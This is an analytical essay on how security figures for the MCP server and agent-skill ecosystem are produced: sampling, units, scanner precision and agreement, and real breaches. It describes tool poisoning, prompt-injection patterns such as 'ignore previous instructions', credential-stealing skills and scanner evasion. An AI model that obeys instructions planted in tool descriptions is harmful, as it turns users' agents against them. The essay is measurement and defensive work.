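# Measuring the security of the AI agent ecosystem: how the figures are made and what sound ones would require

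## What is an AI agent ecosystem, and what would its security state be?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as reading files, sending messages and searching databases. Many of those tools are made by people unconnected to the agent's maker. The agent ecosystem consists of the agents, the tools, the public catalogues that list the tools, and the people who publish and install them. Research groups and security companies have tried to measure how insecure it is, and their figures differ widely. In July 2026, *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) reported that existing security scanners rate 96.89% of tool servers as risky. Two months later, *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) estimated that roughly 7.6% have a serious weakness.

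Both figures concern MCP servers, programs that offer tools and data to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. The 96.89% is the share of servers that scanners marked as risky. Chen and colleagues checked a sample of the alerts by hand and found fewer than half of them justified. Kraishan also started from scanner alerts, but discounted each type of alert by how often it turned out to be false before estimating how many servers had a severe problem. Chen and colleagues gathered servers from public code repositories, while Kraishan took them from the protocol's official catalogue. The two figures can both be accurate because they measure different things, and "the share of insecure servers" has no settled meaning until someone specifies what counts as insecure and which servers are included.

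### One agent and its tools

Suppose a receptionist at a dental practice asks the practice's AI agent which of Friday's patients still owe money. The agent needs the practice's calendar and billing database to answer. These are ordinary uses. Among the first examples in the Model Context Protocol project's introduction are agents that read a Google Calendar and company chatbots connected to databases.

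Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes the exchange. The application that contains the agent opens a separate connection to each MCP server and asks for a list of its tools. The list gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a specification of the input it accepts. The application merges the lists and shows them to the model. The model picks a tool, the application sends the request, and the server returns the result as text, which the model reads before choosing its next action. The model therefore sees a tool's description and results, but normally not its code.

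The practice's calendar server is local. The application starts it on the receptionist's computer and communicates with it directly, without a network. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) points out that such a server runs with the user's permissions and can open the user's files, but nobody can connect to it from elsewhere. The billing server is remote. It runs on a hosting company's machine and answers web requests, possibly from many customers. The protocol recommends a login for remote servers but does not require one. Common hosting platforms give a new server a public address and leave the login to its author, so if the author forgets to add one, anyone can use the server's tools.

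The practice may also have installed a skill, which gives an agent instructions for doing a task. Agent Skills, the home page of the open format, describes a skill as a folder containing a file of written instructions and, optionally, scripts. The agent first loads only the skill's name and description, reads the full instructions when a task seems to match, and can then run the scripts. A skill for wording payment reminders might contain no code and still change what the agent sends to patients.

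Someone at the practice found the calendar server in a registry, one of several public catalogues from which people install servers or skills. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the official registry stores a record of each server (its name, where to get it, how to start it) but not the server's code. It checks that a publisher controls the account or domain in the server's name, and leaves security scanning to the sites that host the code and the marketplaces that copy its records. A listing there is therefore evidence of who published a server, but not of whether anyone has inspected it. Inspection is done with a scanner, a tool that examines code, descriptions or running services and raises alerts, called findings.

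### The ladder of claims

Suppose the calendar server displays reminders by passing each event's title to the computer's shell, the program that runs typed commands. People could make seven different claims about the server's security, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | In the dental practice | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The software exists | A registry lists the calendar server, and it starts | A copy that someone has fetched and run |
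| It has a suspicious pattern | The code builds a shell command out of an event title | A match by a scanner |
| It has a real flaw | Nothing removes a command that someone has hidden in a title | A person or a test that follows the title all the way to the shell |
| An attacker can reach the flaw | Strangers can send the practice invitations, and the server shows them | A path from outside to the flawed code, in the set-up that people really use |
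| An attacker can do harm with it | The hidden command can read the password of the billing database | A working attack on a test copy, and a list of what the server has access to |
| Someone has used it | A stranger sends such an invitation to a real practice | Logs, a recording by a decoy system, or a report from the target |
| Harm followed | A copy of the patient list leaves the practice | An investigation that ties the loss to the flaw |

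A scanner's match is a finding, and it becomes a vulnerability only when someone shows a flaw that lets an attacker do what the owner did not allow. Exploitation is an attacker's actual use of a vulnerability. Exposure means that a service is reachable from the public internet. It fits the ladder less neatly than the other terms because a service can be exposed without having a flaw. *MCP Servers on the Internet*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, reports 69 public MCP services named simply "weather", and their owners may want anyone to be able to request a forecast. A service can also have a flaw that is reachable without exposure, as when the invitation reaches the flaw in the calendar server.

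Even the most basic claim, that the software exists, fails more often than one would expect. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from 7,258 entries in the official registry, all of them packages for local use, and tried once to start each. Only 195 (48.8%) answered. Another 53 needed credentials that Afsar did not supply, two packages were unavailable, and 150 failed to start properly. Some of those would surely start on a second attempt. Still, any percentage of registry entries includes some that do nothing in its denominator. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, had similarly found that more than half of the projects listed in six marketplaces were placeholders, abandoned copies or otherwise of little value.

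Publications are least careful with their wording when they move from pattern to flaw. *Hunt Them All*, from the security company Trend Micro, describes an AI agent that searched about 19,000 code repositories of MCP servers and in its first run "flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities". In the terms used here, those are findings. Some are surely real flaws, but we can't tell how many from a first run. A pattern scanner would flag the calendar server's reminder code even if its author had cleaned the titles in another file.

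The upper claims need evidence from people who watch attackers, and that evidence can lag behind the attacks. nginx-ui is a control panel for the web server nginx, and agents can operate it through MCP. One of its MCP addresses had no login check, so any attacker on the network could call every tool, rewrite the configuration and take over the web server, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-33032* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public list of known vulnerabilities. An assessment in that entry, dated 30 March 2026, grades exploitation as "poc" (proof of concept), which means a public demonstration and no known attack. On 17 April, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Nginx UI* (2026) warned that attackers were already using the flaw. By then, The Hacker News (2026) reported, the intelligence company Recorded Future had put it on a list of 31 flaws that attackers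 exploited in March. A researcher who counted exploited flaws from the official entry on 30 March would therefore have missed one that was exploited that month.

Evidence of harm comes mostly from victims. In November 2026 the German web host Mittwald disclosed that attackers had exploited a flaw in the MCP server through which its customers connect their AI assistants. *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers compromised 56 customer projects and went undetected for eight days. At the time of the report, it was unclear whether the flaw was in Mittwald's own code or in open-source MCP libraries. This matters a great deal for measuring the ecosystem, because other servers could share a flaw in the libraries.

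The company Chainstack reported a breach in the same month. EconoTimes' *Chainstack Breach May Have Exposed Customer Account Data* (2026) describes an MCP server with no login and full administrator rights over a development system. The attacker came in through a test environment and eventually queried a production database with customers' names and email addresses. The server's code may have worked as its programmers intended, and a scan of it could easily miss that somebody was running the server without a login and with such broad rights.

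Counts get smaller towards the top of the ladder for two reasons. Fewer servers have been exploited than contain a suspicious line of code. Fewer people can also see the exploitation, because anyone can scan public code but evidence of a theft is usually in one company's logs. A small count of incidents could therefore mean few attacks or many unseen ones.

### Why there is no single figure

The security state of the ecosystem is best thought of as a set of shares, one for each claim on the ladder, for a stated population on a stated date. Separately measured shares can be multiplied together only if the measurements cover the same servers.

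Take 1,000 servers, of which 80 have a real flaw and 300 are reachable from the internet. If flaws and reachability had nothing to do with each other, the expected number with both would be

$$1000 \times \frac{80}{1000} \times \frac{300}{1000} = 24.$$

The two totals alone allow any number from 0 to 80. All the flawed servers might be local packages, or the authors who leave flaws might be the same people who leave servers open. Kraishan's scanner gives some reason to doubt that flaws and open access are unrelated. It found patterns of over-broad rights or forwarded credentials in 2.09% of remote servers and 1.25% of locally installed ones. These are raw findings for only two kinds of weakness, but they are enough to make 24 a guess.

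A figure for the ecosystem's security depends as much on which servers are counted as on which property is measured. Anthropic's directory for its assistant Claude lists over 950 MCP servers, which millions of people use every day, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*. The official registry held 24,135 servers in Afsar's count of 22 August 2026, and of the 14,353 that Kraishan scanned, 7,156 had no stars, the bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like. Stars are a crude measure of use, but the share of listed servers with a flaw could easily be several times higher or lower than the share of users who depend on a flawed server.

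Published figures mostly come in three kinds. A scanner percentage is the share of a collection of servers or skills for which a scanner raised an alert, so it belongs at the level of suspicious patterns. An exposure count is the number of services that respond as MCP servers to an internet scan. Censys found 12,520 on 28 April 2026, without running any of their tools. A CVE total is the number of relevant entries in the public list of known vulnerabilities (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), and it covers only flaws that somebody found and reported. It also depends on how entries are sorted. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started from 119 CVE records and kept 24, because "MCP" has other meanings.

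### Why a young ecosystem is harder to measure

The Model Context Protocol (2025) project launched its official registry in September 2025. Afsar counted 16,548 servers in it on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22 August, an increase of 46% in 39 days, or about 195 servers a day. Kraishan also counted the whole registry in August and found 21,643. Thirteen days of growth at Afsar's rate would account for the gap, so two accurate counts of the registry in the same month can differ by about 2,500.

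The ecosystem's composition changes along with its size. Between Afsar's two counts, servers that exist only as remote services rose from 42.6% to 49.7% of the registry, overtaking those that exist only as installable packages. The kind of package that Afsar was able to test grew in number but fell from 35.1% to 30.7% of the registry. A researcher who repeated last year's test on the same kind of server would be describing a smaller share of the ecosystem, and that alone might change the headline figure.

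Individual servers also appear, change and disappear between measurements, and the rate at which they do so is called churn. Padilla confirmed 464 live servers in one round of tests in July 2026 and found 41.6% of them gone about three days later. Among servers with more than one published version, Kraishan found that 51.1% had changed their description, packages or network address between versions. Most of those servers first changed on the day they were published. Older catalogues of software packages have had a decade to add signatures, records of origin and automated malware checks, which researchers can use to reconstruct what people were installing at an earlier date. The MCP registry largely lacks these. It does not store tool definitions at all, so a tool's behaviour can change without any record there.

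The tools used to measure the ecosystem have to change too. Censys began collecting data on MCP servers on 24 April 2026, and its total passed 21,000 by 6 May. Much of that rise may come from the scan finding servers that already existed. In July the protocol changed, in what the Model Context Protocol (2026) project called its largest revision since launch. Until then a client opened a session with a fixed greeting, and Afsar's test, for example, recognised a working server by its reply. Under the new version each request stands alone, and a client sends a different request to find out what a server supports. A scan that sends only the old greeting may miss servers that support only the new version, and its operators could mistake the shortfall for a decline in the number of servers.

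## What does a percentage of risky servers count?

A percentage of risky servers depends on which servers the study includes (the population), what counts as one server (the unit) and what makes a server "risky" (the test). Researchers usually explain all three in their papers, but readers of an abstract or a news story often see only the percentage and may compare it with one based on a different population, unit and test.

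### Which servers are in the study

Nobody has a complete list of MCP servers, so researchers build their own from searches and catalogues, and the rules they use can change the size of the list by a factor of forty. Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, searched GitHub for code repositories using 24 variants of terms such as "mcp server". They left out plain "mcp" because it also brings up a toolkit for modifying the game Minecraft. The search returned 325,580 results, of which 148,919 were distinct repositories. They then removed repositories that were empty, inactive or without code, and kept those with at least three stars, three contributors or 50 commits (recorded changes). This left 33,319 repositories, whereas requiring all three thresholds would have left 3,703.

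Suppose a scanner found 1,000 flawed repositories, all of them among those 3,703. They would be 0.7% of the distinct search results, 3.0% of the filtered set and 27% of the strictest one. I don't think any of these is obviously the right denominator. A student's abandoned experiment is a real repository, but it puts hardly anyone at risk. The search also returned products that only use MCP somewhere, so even the filtered set is not a list of servers.

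A popularity filter matters just as much for the 7.2% that Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*. In March 2025 they gathered 1,899 servers, 343 from a list that Anthropic maintained and 1,556 from a GitHub search for code that imports the protocol's official libraries. They dropped the 1,316 with fewer than ten stars and ran SonarQube, a general-purpose scanner that checks code against fixed rules, on the rest. It raised 277 security findings in 42 of the 583 remaining repositories, or 7.2%.

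SonarQube found nothing in the 61 repositories that Hasan and colleagues class as official, meaning that an organisation built the server for its own product. The rate among the other 522 was 8.0%. Running the same tool only on official servers would have given a rate of zero.

Hasan and colleagues also looked for tool poisoning, in which someone hides instructions to the model in a tool's description. They used mcp-scan, a scanner made for MCP, which needed each server installed and running with its credentials, so they tried it on a random 83 of the 583 servers. Sixty scans worked, and another 13 did after the scanner's developers fixed a fault. They report potential tool poisoning in 5.5% of servers but give no count. That percentage matches 4 of the 73 servers successfully scanned, while 4 of 83 would be 4.8% and 5 of 83 would be 6.0%.

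*MCP Security Statistics 2026* (Kumar, 2026) reports this result as about 5.5% of 1,899 servers, which would be 104 poisoned servers instead of four suspected ones out of 73. The mistake is easy to make because the original paper's abstract mentions 1,899 servers, then gives the 5.5% two sentences later without mentioning the 73. With four cases in 73, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to about 13%, and that accounts only for sampling error, not for mistakes by the scanner.

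Catalogues also contain dead entries. Of 16,950 entries, Guo and colleagues kept 8,060 valid servers and 341 client programs after discarding the dead ones. A code scanner can't find flaws in a placeholder without code, so counting dead entries lowers the percentage. If 10% of the valid servers had a flaw, that would be 806 servers, or 4.8% of all entries.

Deciding which entries are valid is also hard. Guo and colleagues excluded repositories with only an initial commit, unmodified copies, and projects whose last commit was more than twelve months old. They checked 500 entries by hand and estimated that the filter was 93.5% accurate. Yet they also report that 21.9% of the servers that passed had been inactive for over a year. They finished collecting in September 2025, and Anthropic released the protocol in November 2024. Unless the dates are wrong, about 1,765 of the "valid" servers were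 last changed before MCP was public, and it is hard to see how they could be MCP servers.

### What counts as one server

Suppose the dental practice's calendar server has its code in one GitHub repository, is published as two packages and is listed in three catalogues. It offers 12 tools, and 400 people have installed it. The unsafe reminder display then counts as one flawed repository, two flawed packages, three flawed catalogue entries, one flawed tool out of 12, or 400 affected installations. An internet scan would count no flawed services, because the server is local.

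The study with the largest headline population shows how much the unit can matter. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 entries from six catalogues in June and July 2025. They ran their scanner only on the four catalogues that are indexes linking to code elsewhere (mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP), which held 52,539 of the entries. The scanner looks for dangerous operations in the code, such as running a command, and checks whether the operation is inside a tool that an agent can call. It flagged 833 servers.

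Dividing 833 by all 67,057 entries gives 1.2%, but the scanner never covered two of the catalogues in that total. Across the four it did cover, the share is 1.6%. The scanner also failed on many of those entries because the repository no longer existed, the server had no tools, or the code contained syntax errors. Li and Gao report how many entries it processed successfully in each catalogue, and these add up to 31,058. Out of those, the share is 2.7%.

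Li and Gao label the 31,058 as *tools*, but they must in practice mean servers, or something close to it. Their own rates divide flagged servers by these numbers (377 of 8,484 for mcp.so, or 4.44%), and 31,058 tools from 52,539 entries would be less than one tool per entry. *Your AI Can Be Given Secret Instructions in Plain English* (2026), a study by the browser-security company Island, covers 475,865 tools in 33,563 published server builds, or about 14 tools each. If the label were right, and Li and Gao's servers had as many tools as Island's, the 31,058 tools would belong to only about 2,200 servers, and the 833 flagged servers would be 38% of them. I'd go with 2.7%, which assumes that "tools" means servers.

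The 833 may also include duplicates. It is the sum of separate totals for the four catalogues (377, 148, 151 and 157), so a flawed server listed in two of them could count twice. Guo and colleagues' table of six marketplaces shows 47,426 listings for 16,950 distinct servers, an average of 2.8 each. They also report that only 32.3% of projects (41.9% in their introduction) appear in more than one marketplace. The lower figure is too small to produce that average unless some marketplaces list the same server more than once.

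Duplicates always inflate a count, but they change a percentage only if flawed servers have, on average, more or fewer listings than sound ones. If 10 of 100 servers are flawed, and each flawed server has three listings while each sound one has one, then 30 of the 120 listings are for flawed servers. That is 25% of listings, though only 10% of servers are flawed.

Removing duplicates is not always right, because some risks come from the entry, not the code. When a developer renames a GitHub account, GitHub forwards visitors from the old address to the new one. Anyone can then register the abandoned name and put their own code at the old address. Li and Gao found 304 entries open to this attack, and another 212 whose owners had deleted their accounts, which let a stranger take over the name. MCP Market listed a server called Share at its developer's old address, while a second entry gave the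 new one. A code scanner that followed both links would have reached the same code and given both entries the same result, though only the old entry was open to hijacking.

A repository is an awkward unit to count because it can contain far more than a server. Only five of the repositories that Hasan and colleagues scanned had more than five findings. All five were existing products to which the developers had added MCP, and 85% of the findings in these repositories were in configuration files. Some of those flaws may be serious, but they may have little to do with what an agent can reach.

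Counting servers also makes a property look much more common than counting tools does. If a share $q$ of tools has some property, scattered at random, and every server has $k$ tools, then the share of servers with at least one such tool is

$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

Island reports that 40.6% of builds have at least one tool that appears able to reach files or credentials, run code or take destructive action. With 14 tools per build, the formula gives 40.6% when $q$, the share of tools with these abilities, is only 3.7%. The true share is probably higher, because the formula assumes such tools are spread at random and in practice they cluster (a file-management server will have several tools that touch files). It could still be far below 40.6%.

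### What makes a server "risky"

Island's study is useful because it reports many tests on the same builds, all from July 2026. The scanner read the code and tool descriptions without running the servers.

| What the scanner found in a build | Share of builds |
|---|---|
| Any finding, apart from harmless inventory notes | 49% |
| A tool that appears able to reach sensitive data or take consequential action | 40.6% |
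| A match with a rule that Island prioritises for review | 36% |
| A pattern for running code or commands | 7.8% |
| A setting that may accept connections on every network interface | 6.6% |
| A sign of instructions aimed at the model, or of manipulated output | 3.3% |
| Output that can deceive the person reading the terminal | 0.8% |

Any of these could be called "the share of risky servers". Island says that the 36% reflects its own priorities for review and that the matches are not confirmed vulnerabilities. The 40.6% includes servers that have to read files to do their job, such as file managers, so it doesn't measure defects. Narrower tests give much smaller numbers. Only 30 builds, or 0.09%, combined a pattern of network exposure with a marker for switching off the login, and the marker shows only that the option exists. The 49% got the attention, as in Mitchell's (2026) *Island flags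 security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers*, though Mitchell repeats Island's caveats.

Deciding what counts as a security issue can change the percentage of risky servers by tens of points. TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You*, a follow-up to Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, matched 9,695 servers with their entries in public directories. The researchers' audit had found security issues in 5,832 of them (60%), but for 3,573 of these the only issue was that the server had no login. The researchers decided not to count that on its own, which left 2,259 servers (23%). That decision seems reasonable to me for local servers, but much less so for remote ones.

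Tests that look for sensitive functions are broader still. Guo and colleagues searched code for functions that make network requests, run commands, evaluate code, handle files or change web pages. They found at least one such function in 4,095 servers, or 51% of the valid ones. Since the list includes the ordinary functions for fetching a web page, a server that looks up the weather would match. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that 11.2% of servers may call sensitive functions, without explaining how the two figures relate.

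Even researchers looking for roughly the same thing get very different results. For instructions planted in tool descriptions, Hasan and colleagues report 5.5% and Island reports 3.3%. Island's figure includes manipulated output, and Island describes it as an order of magnitude. Li and Gao found suspicious descriptions in 18 servers, or 0.06% of the 31,058. They searched for phrases like "ignore previous instruction" and for labels meant to draw a model's attention, such as "important". An attacker who worded the instruction differently would escape that test. The populations also differ, so it isn't possible to say how much of the nearly hundredfold gap between 5.5% and 0.06% comes from the tests.

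When Li and Gao read the 18 by hand, most turned out to be demonstrations. One, damn-vulnerable-MCP-server, was deliberately insecure so that it could be used for teaching. A good scanner should flag such a server, and it belongs in any count of flawed code, but it makes little sense in an estimate of the danger to ordinary users, who have no reason to install it. Li and Gao judged that five of the 18 had a real though unintended problem. The descriptions in those five included instructions for the model to call another tool by name, and the agent might pick a tool of the same name from a different server.

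Flaws also differ in whom they put at risk. Half of the 42 repositories that make up Hasan and colleagues' 7.2% had exposed credentials. If a developer leaves an OpenAI key in the code, a thief can run up a bill in the developer's name, but the people who installed the server may lose nothing. A leaked GitHub token is worse for them because an attacker may be able to use it to change the server. Li and Gao found nine such tokens among 5,659 configuration examples on mcp.so, and five still worked in July 2025.

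### Weighting by use

All these percentages give every server the same weight, whether ten people use it or ten thousand. If server $i$ has $n_i$ installations, and $f_i$ is 1 when the server is flawed and 0 when it is not, then

$$\text{share of installations affected} = \frac{\sum_i n_i f_i}{\sum_i n_i}.$$

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 servers are flawed. Ten of the 1,000 servers have 9,000 installations each, and the other 990 have 10 each. The ten popular servers therefore account for about 90% of the 99,900 installations.

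If all 100 flawed servers are in the unpopular tail, the flaws affect 1,000 installations, or 1.0%. If 99 are in the tail and one is popular, they affect 9,000 + 990 = 9,990 installations, or exactly 10%. If all ten popular servers are among the 100, they affect 91% of installations. The headline would be "10% of servers" in all three cases.

Random sampling doesn't solve this. A researcher who drew 100 of these 1,000 servers at random would have about a 35% chance of missing all ten popular ones. A sample that missed them could give a fair estimate of the share of flawed servers, but it would contain nothing about the software behind 90% of the installations. When use is this uneven, it is better to examine every popular server and sample only the rest.

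There is little evidence on whether flaws concentrate in servers that few people use. TrendAI reports that the average number of issues per server hardly changes with the number of stars, and concludes that popularity is no guide to safety. But the researchers seem to have averaged only over the servers that had issues. If so, they showed that flawed popular servers have about as many issues as flawed obscure ones, but not that popular servers are equally likely to be flawed, which is what we need to know for the weighting. Hasan and colleagues' clean result for official servers is evidence against TrendAI's conclusion, though it rests on 61 repositories and one scanner.

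None of these studies weighted its headline percentage by installations, and GitHub stars, the usual substitute, are a poor one. A person can star a server without ever installing it, and the star remains if they later uninstall the server. Stars also belong to the whole repository, so when a large product adds a small MCP server, the server is credited with every star the product already had. Installation counts may not mean much for remote servers either, because one running copy can serve thousands of customers.

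Some researchers limit the population to popular servers from the start. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, collected the 296 most popular MCP servers to test a permission system for them, when the Pulse MCP catalogue alone listed over 6,000. A percentage from a set like that would come closer to what most users face, but it would miss attacks that rely on obscurity, such as a fake server aimed at a single company.

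## How often are the security scanners right?

Almost every percentage of risky servers or skills is based on alerts that nobody has checked one by one. A scanner can flag sound items or miss flawed ones, and researchers describe these errors with three rates. Precision is the share of findings that are real. Sensitivity is the share of flawed items that the scanner flags, and specificity is the share of sound items that it does not flag. A scanner that flagged every server would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, so a good score on one of these two rates means little without the other.

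### What each type of scanner can see

The simplest scanners search code and descriptions for text that matches a list of patterns, such as a call to the shell or the phrase "ignore previous instructions". This is fast, and it works when an attacker has written the attack out openly, but a match doesn't show what the text is for. In *Scientific Agent Skills*, Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) report that a scan of the 163 skills in a library they maintain produced 988 findings, 34 of them critical. Three rules accounted for 28 of the critical findings, and all three fire when a skill reads an environment variable (a setting in which programs often keep passwords) and also makes a network call. A skill that steals passwords would do that, but so would any skill that logs in to its own service with the user's key. When the maintainers checked the 33 critical findings of an earlier scan,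 they concluded that none was a real problem. They were judging their own work, though their records also list one genuine finding, which they fixed.

Data-flow analysis follows a piece of data through a program. In the dental practice's calendar server, it would start from the event title, which a stranger can write, and check whether that text can reach the shell without passing through code that cleans it. It would find a cleaning step even in another file, and so avoid a false alarm. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) introduced a scanner of this kind that flagged none of 130 sound servers and missed only 10 of 130 flawed ones. The same team built the scanner and ran the test, and some of the flaws it missed were of types it does not yet cover, such as hostile commands inside a database query. The method also cannot check a skill that consists of English instructions, because there is no code to follow.

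Antivirus services recognise malware that has been seen before. VirusTotal, the best known, runs files through about 70 antivirus engines and checks the reputation of web addresses. Most skills contain little for it to scan. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) examined 67,453 skills from ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, and found that only 10% included code files.

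A language model can read a skill's instructions and scripts together and judge whether they fit its stated purpose, which no list of patterns can do. But it may also invent a problem or mistake a powerful tool for a dangerous one. Trend Micro scanned MCP servers with an agent built on Google's Gemini, which produced 17,558 findings. A second agent using the same model removed obvious inventions, leaving just over 15,000. The researchers then gave a random sample of 2,287 of these to an agent built on another company's model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which agreed with 438 (19%). Either the first model raised many false alarms or the second overlooked real flaws, and a person would have to read the code to tell which.

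### False alarms

The largest check of MCP scanners comes from the study that produced the figure of 96.89% risky servers. Chen and colleagues wanted servers they could run, because some flaws appear only when a server is running. They used several AI agents to work out what software each repository needed, try to build it, read the errors and repair the faults. A server counted as running only if it answered real protocol requests. From 113,927 entries they obtained 64,611 distinct servers, of which more than 37,288 ran. The team's first collection, released seven months earlier in *MCPZoo* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), held 16,356 running servers.

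The scanners' results were inconsistent with one another, and their precision in the hand-checked sample was below 50%. Kraishan checked a different scanner by hand and found a similar precision of 56%.

Halving the 96.89% would not give the share of flawed servers, because the researchers checked individual alerts, and a server can have many. If a server has five alerts, each with an independent 40% chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. But if all five alerts come from one mistaken rule, they are all false. A proper correction requires error rates for whole servers.

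Counting a server or skill as risky when any one of several scanners flags it also pushes the total up. The marketplace Skills.sh runs three scanners, which flagged 13.8%, 7.7% and 3.8% of the skills they scanned. The share flagged by at least one was 19.3%. Each new scanner can only add to the total, and some of what it adds will be its own false alarms.

Those figures come from *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), a study of 238,180 distinct skills collected from GitHub and three marketplaces. The marketplaces' own scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. Much of that spread seems to come from differences between the scanners. When the researchers ran Cisco's skill scanner on ClawHub and Skills.sh, it flagged 16.7% of skills on the first and 14.0% on the second.

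To find out how many alerts were false, Holzbauer and colleagues examined the code repository containing each skill. A skill that deletes cloud servers looks alarming on its own, but much less so in a well-documented project for managing cloud servers. They started with skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own language-model analyser had flagged as serious, then excluded those from ClawHub, which have no GitHub repository. They randomly sampled 3,000 pairs of skill and repository and obtained the code for 2,887. A language model compared each skill with its repository, and 15 pairs (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

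The 46.8% in the paper's abstract is a share of all ClawHub skills, while the 0.52% is a share of pairs that two scanners had already flagged, none of them from ClawHub. So the two figures are not a before and after. The 0.52% does suggest that most of the two scanners' alerts on those pairs were false.

This evidence is limited because a good repository doesn't show that a skill is harmless. An attacker can write documentation that matches a malicious skill, or add the skill to a copy of an honest project. The model also received at most 200 lines of the skill's instructions and the project's introduction, plus up to three other files of 100 lines each, so it could easily have missed hostile code elsewhere. Two researchers reviewed 18 of the flagged repositories and judged all of them benign, but if 15% of the flagged repositories were malicious, a sample of 18 would still contain none about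 one time in twenty.

Attackers can also compromise skills by hijacking abandoned addresses, a weakness Li and Gao found among MCP servers. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills that depended on seven repositories with abandoned addresses. One of those repositories had 159 stars. Before a takeover, neither scanning the skill nor inspecting its repository would have raised any concern.

### When scanners disagree

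Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on the 27,111 Skills.sh skills that all five had examined. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them (31%). Of these, 6,032 were flagged by only one scanner and 33 by all five.

Koc and colleagues found the same pattern on ClawHub in a snapshot from 31 May 2026. The registry runs three scanners: VirusTotal; a static scanner that searches for patterns in text and code; and SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that uses a language model to look for risky instructions and excessive permissions. At least one of them flagged 35,600 skills, or 52.8% of the registry. Of those, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the registry.

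Some agreement happens by luck, so Koc and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of skills on which two scanners agree, whether both flag the skill or both pass it. $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each flagged skills at random at its usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

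SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of skills and the static scanner 6.6%. At random, both would flag 3.2% of skills and both would pass 47.9%, so they would agree on 51.1%. They actually agreed on 55.1%, which gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.551 - 0.511}{1 - 0.511} \approx 0.08.$$

That is the highest kappa for any pair of the three scanners; the lowest is 0.045. The value is low partly because SkillSpector flagged seven times as many skills as the static scanner. SkillSpector flagged 79% of the static scanner's 4,434 skills, but even if it had flagged all of them, kappa would have reached only 0.14. VirusTotal and the static scanner are a better example of real disagreement. They flagged similar numbers of skills (5,225 and 4,434) but had only 586 in common, compared with about 340 expected by chance.

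Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners disagree because they examine different things, so they don't take the disagreement as a sign that the scanners are bad. VirusTotal checks files and their reputation, the static scanner looks for patterns, and SkillSpector examines what the instructions tell an agent to do. Their evidence is that VirusTotal flagged 73% of the 206 skills that the registry's final verdict called malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 7%. Among the 25,504 skills with a verdict of "suspicious", VirusTotal flagged 13% and SkillSpector flagged 75%.

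This is plausible, but Koc and colleagues are not neutral, because they work for the OpenClaw Foundation, which runs the registry, and for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector. The final verdict also depends on the scanners, because a language model reaches it after reading their results. The researchers acknowledge this circularity and call the verdicts a "silver standard", meaning labels that no person has confirmed.

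*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared scanners with human judgement. Two people with software-security experience labelled 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results, then resolved their disagreements. They flagged a skill if it had a definite problem that deserved human review, which is a broader test than malice. The researchers drew the sample from 276 skills whose files they could match exactly to an archived copy, and weighted the results to represent all 276.

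| Scanner | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 67% | 61% | 81% |
| Static scanner | 75% | 22% | 95% |
| VirusTotal | 51% | 25% | 85% |

Running all three scanners caught only slightly more than running the best one, which suggests that the tools don't each cover a different set of problems. Xiong and Zhang's rates imply that about 107 of the 276 skills deserved a flag, and that all three scanners missed about 37 of those. Together the scanners caught about 65%, against 61% for the language model alone. The question that the reviewers answered favours the language model, because antivirus software isn't built to notice that a skill's description leaves something out. On a sample full of known malware, VirusTotal would probably add more.

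### Attacks that scanners miss

False alarms waste reviewers' time, but a missed attack can reach users with a clean report. Researchers measure misses by creating attacks and running scanners on them. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 types of attack, and tested two popular scanners on them. One was mcp-scan, which Hasan and colleagues used to get their 5.5% tool-poisoning figure. It detected four of the 120, all with poisoned tool descriptions, because it focuses on descriptions and how information moves between tools. It also has to start each server to scan it, so any malicious startup code runs before the scan finishes.

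The other scanner, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, gives a server's settings and source code to a language model. It caught all ten servers with malicious startup code, but only two of the ten that returned misleading results to the agent. Its reports were unstable, and each scan took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50. Scanning Chen and colleagues' 64,611 servers at that price would cost about $32,000. The 120 test servers were assembled from a small stock of components, including ten malicious tools, so they cover less of the variety of real attacks than 120 separately built servers would.

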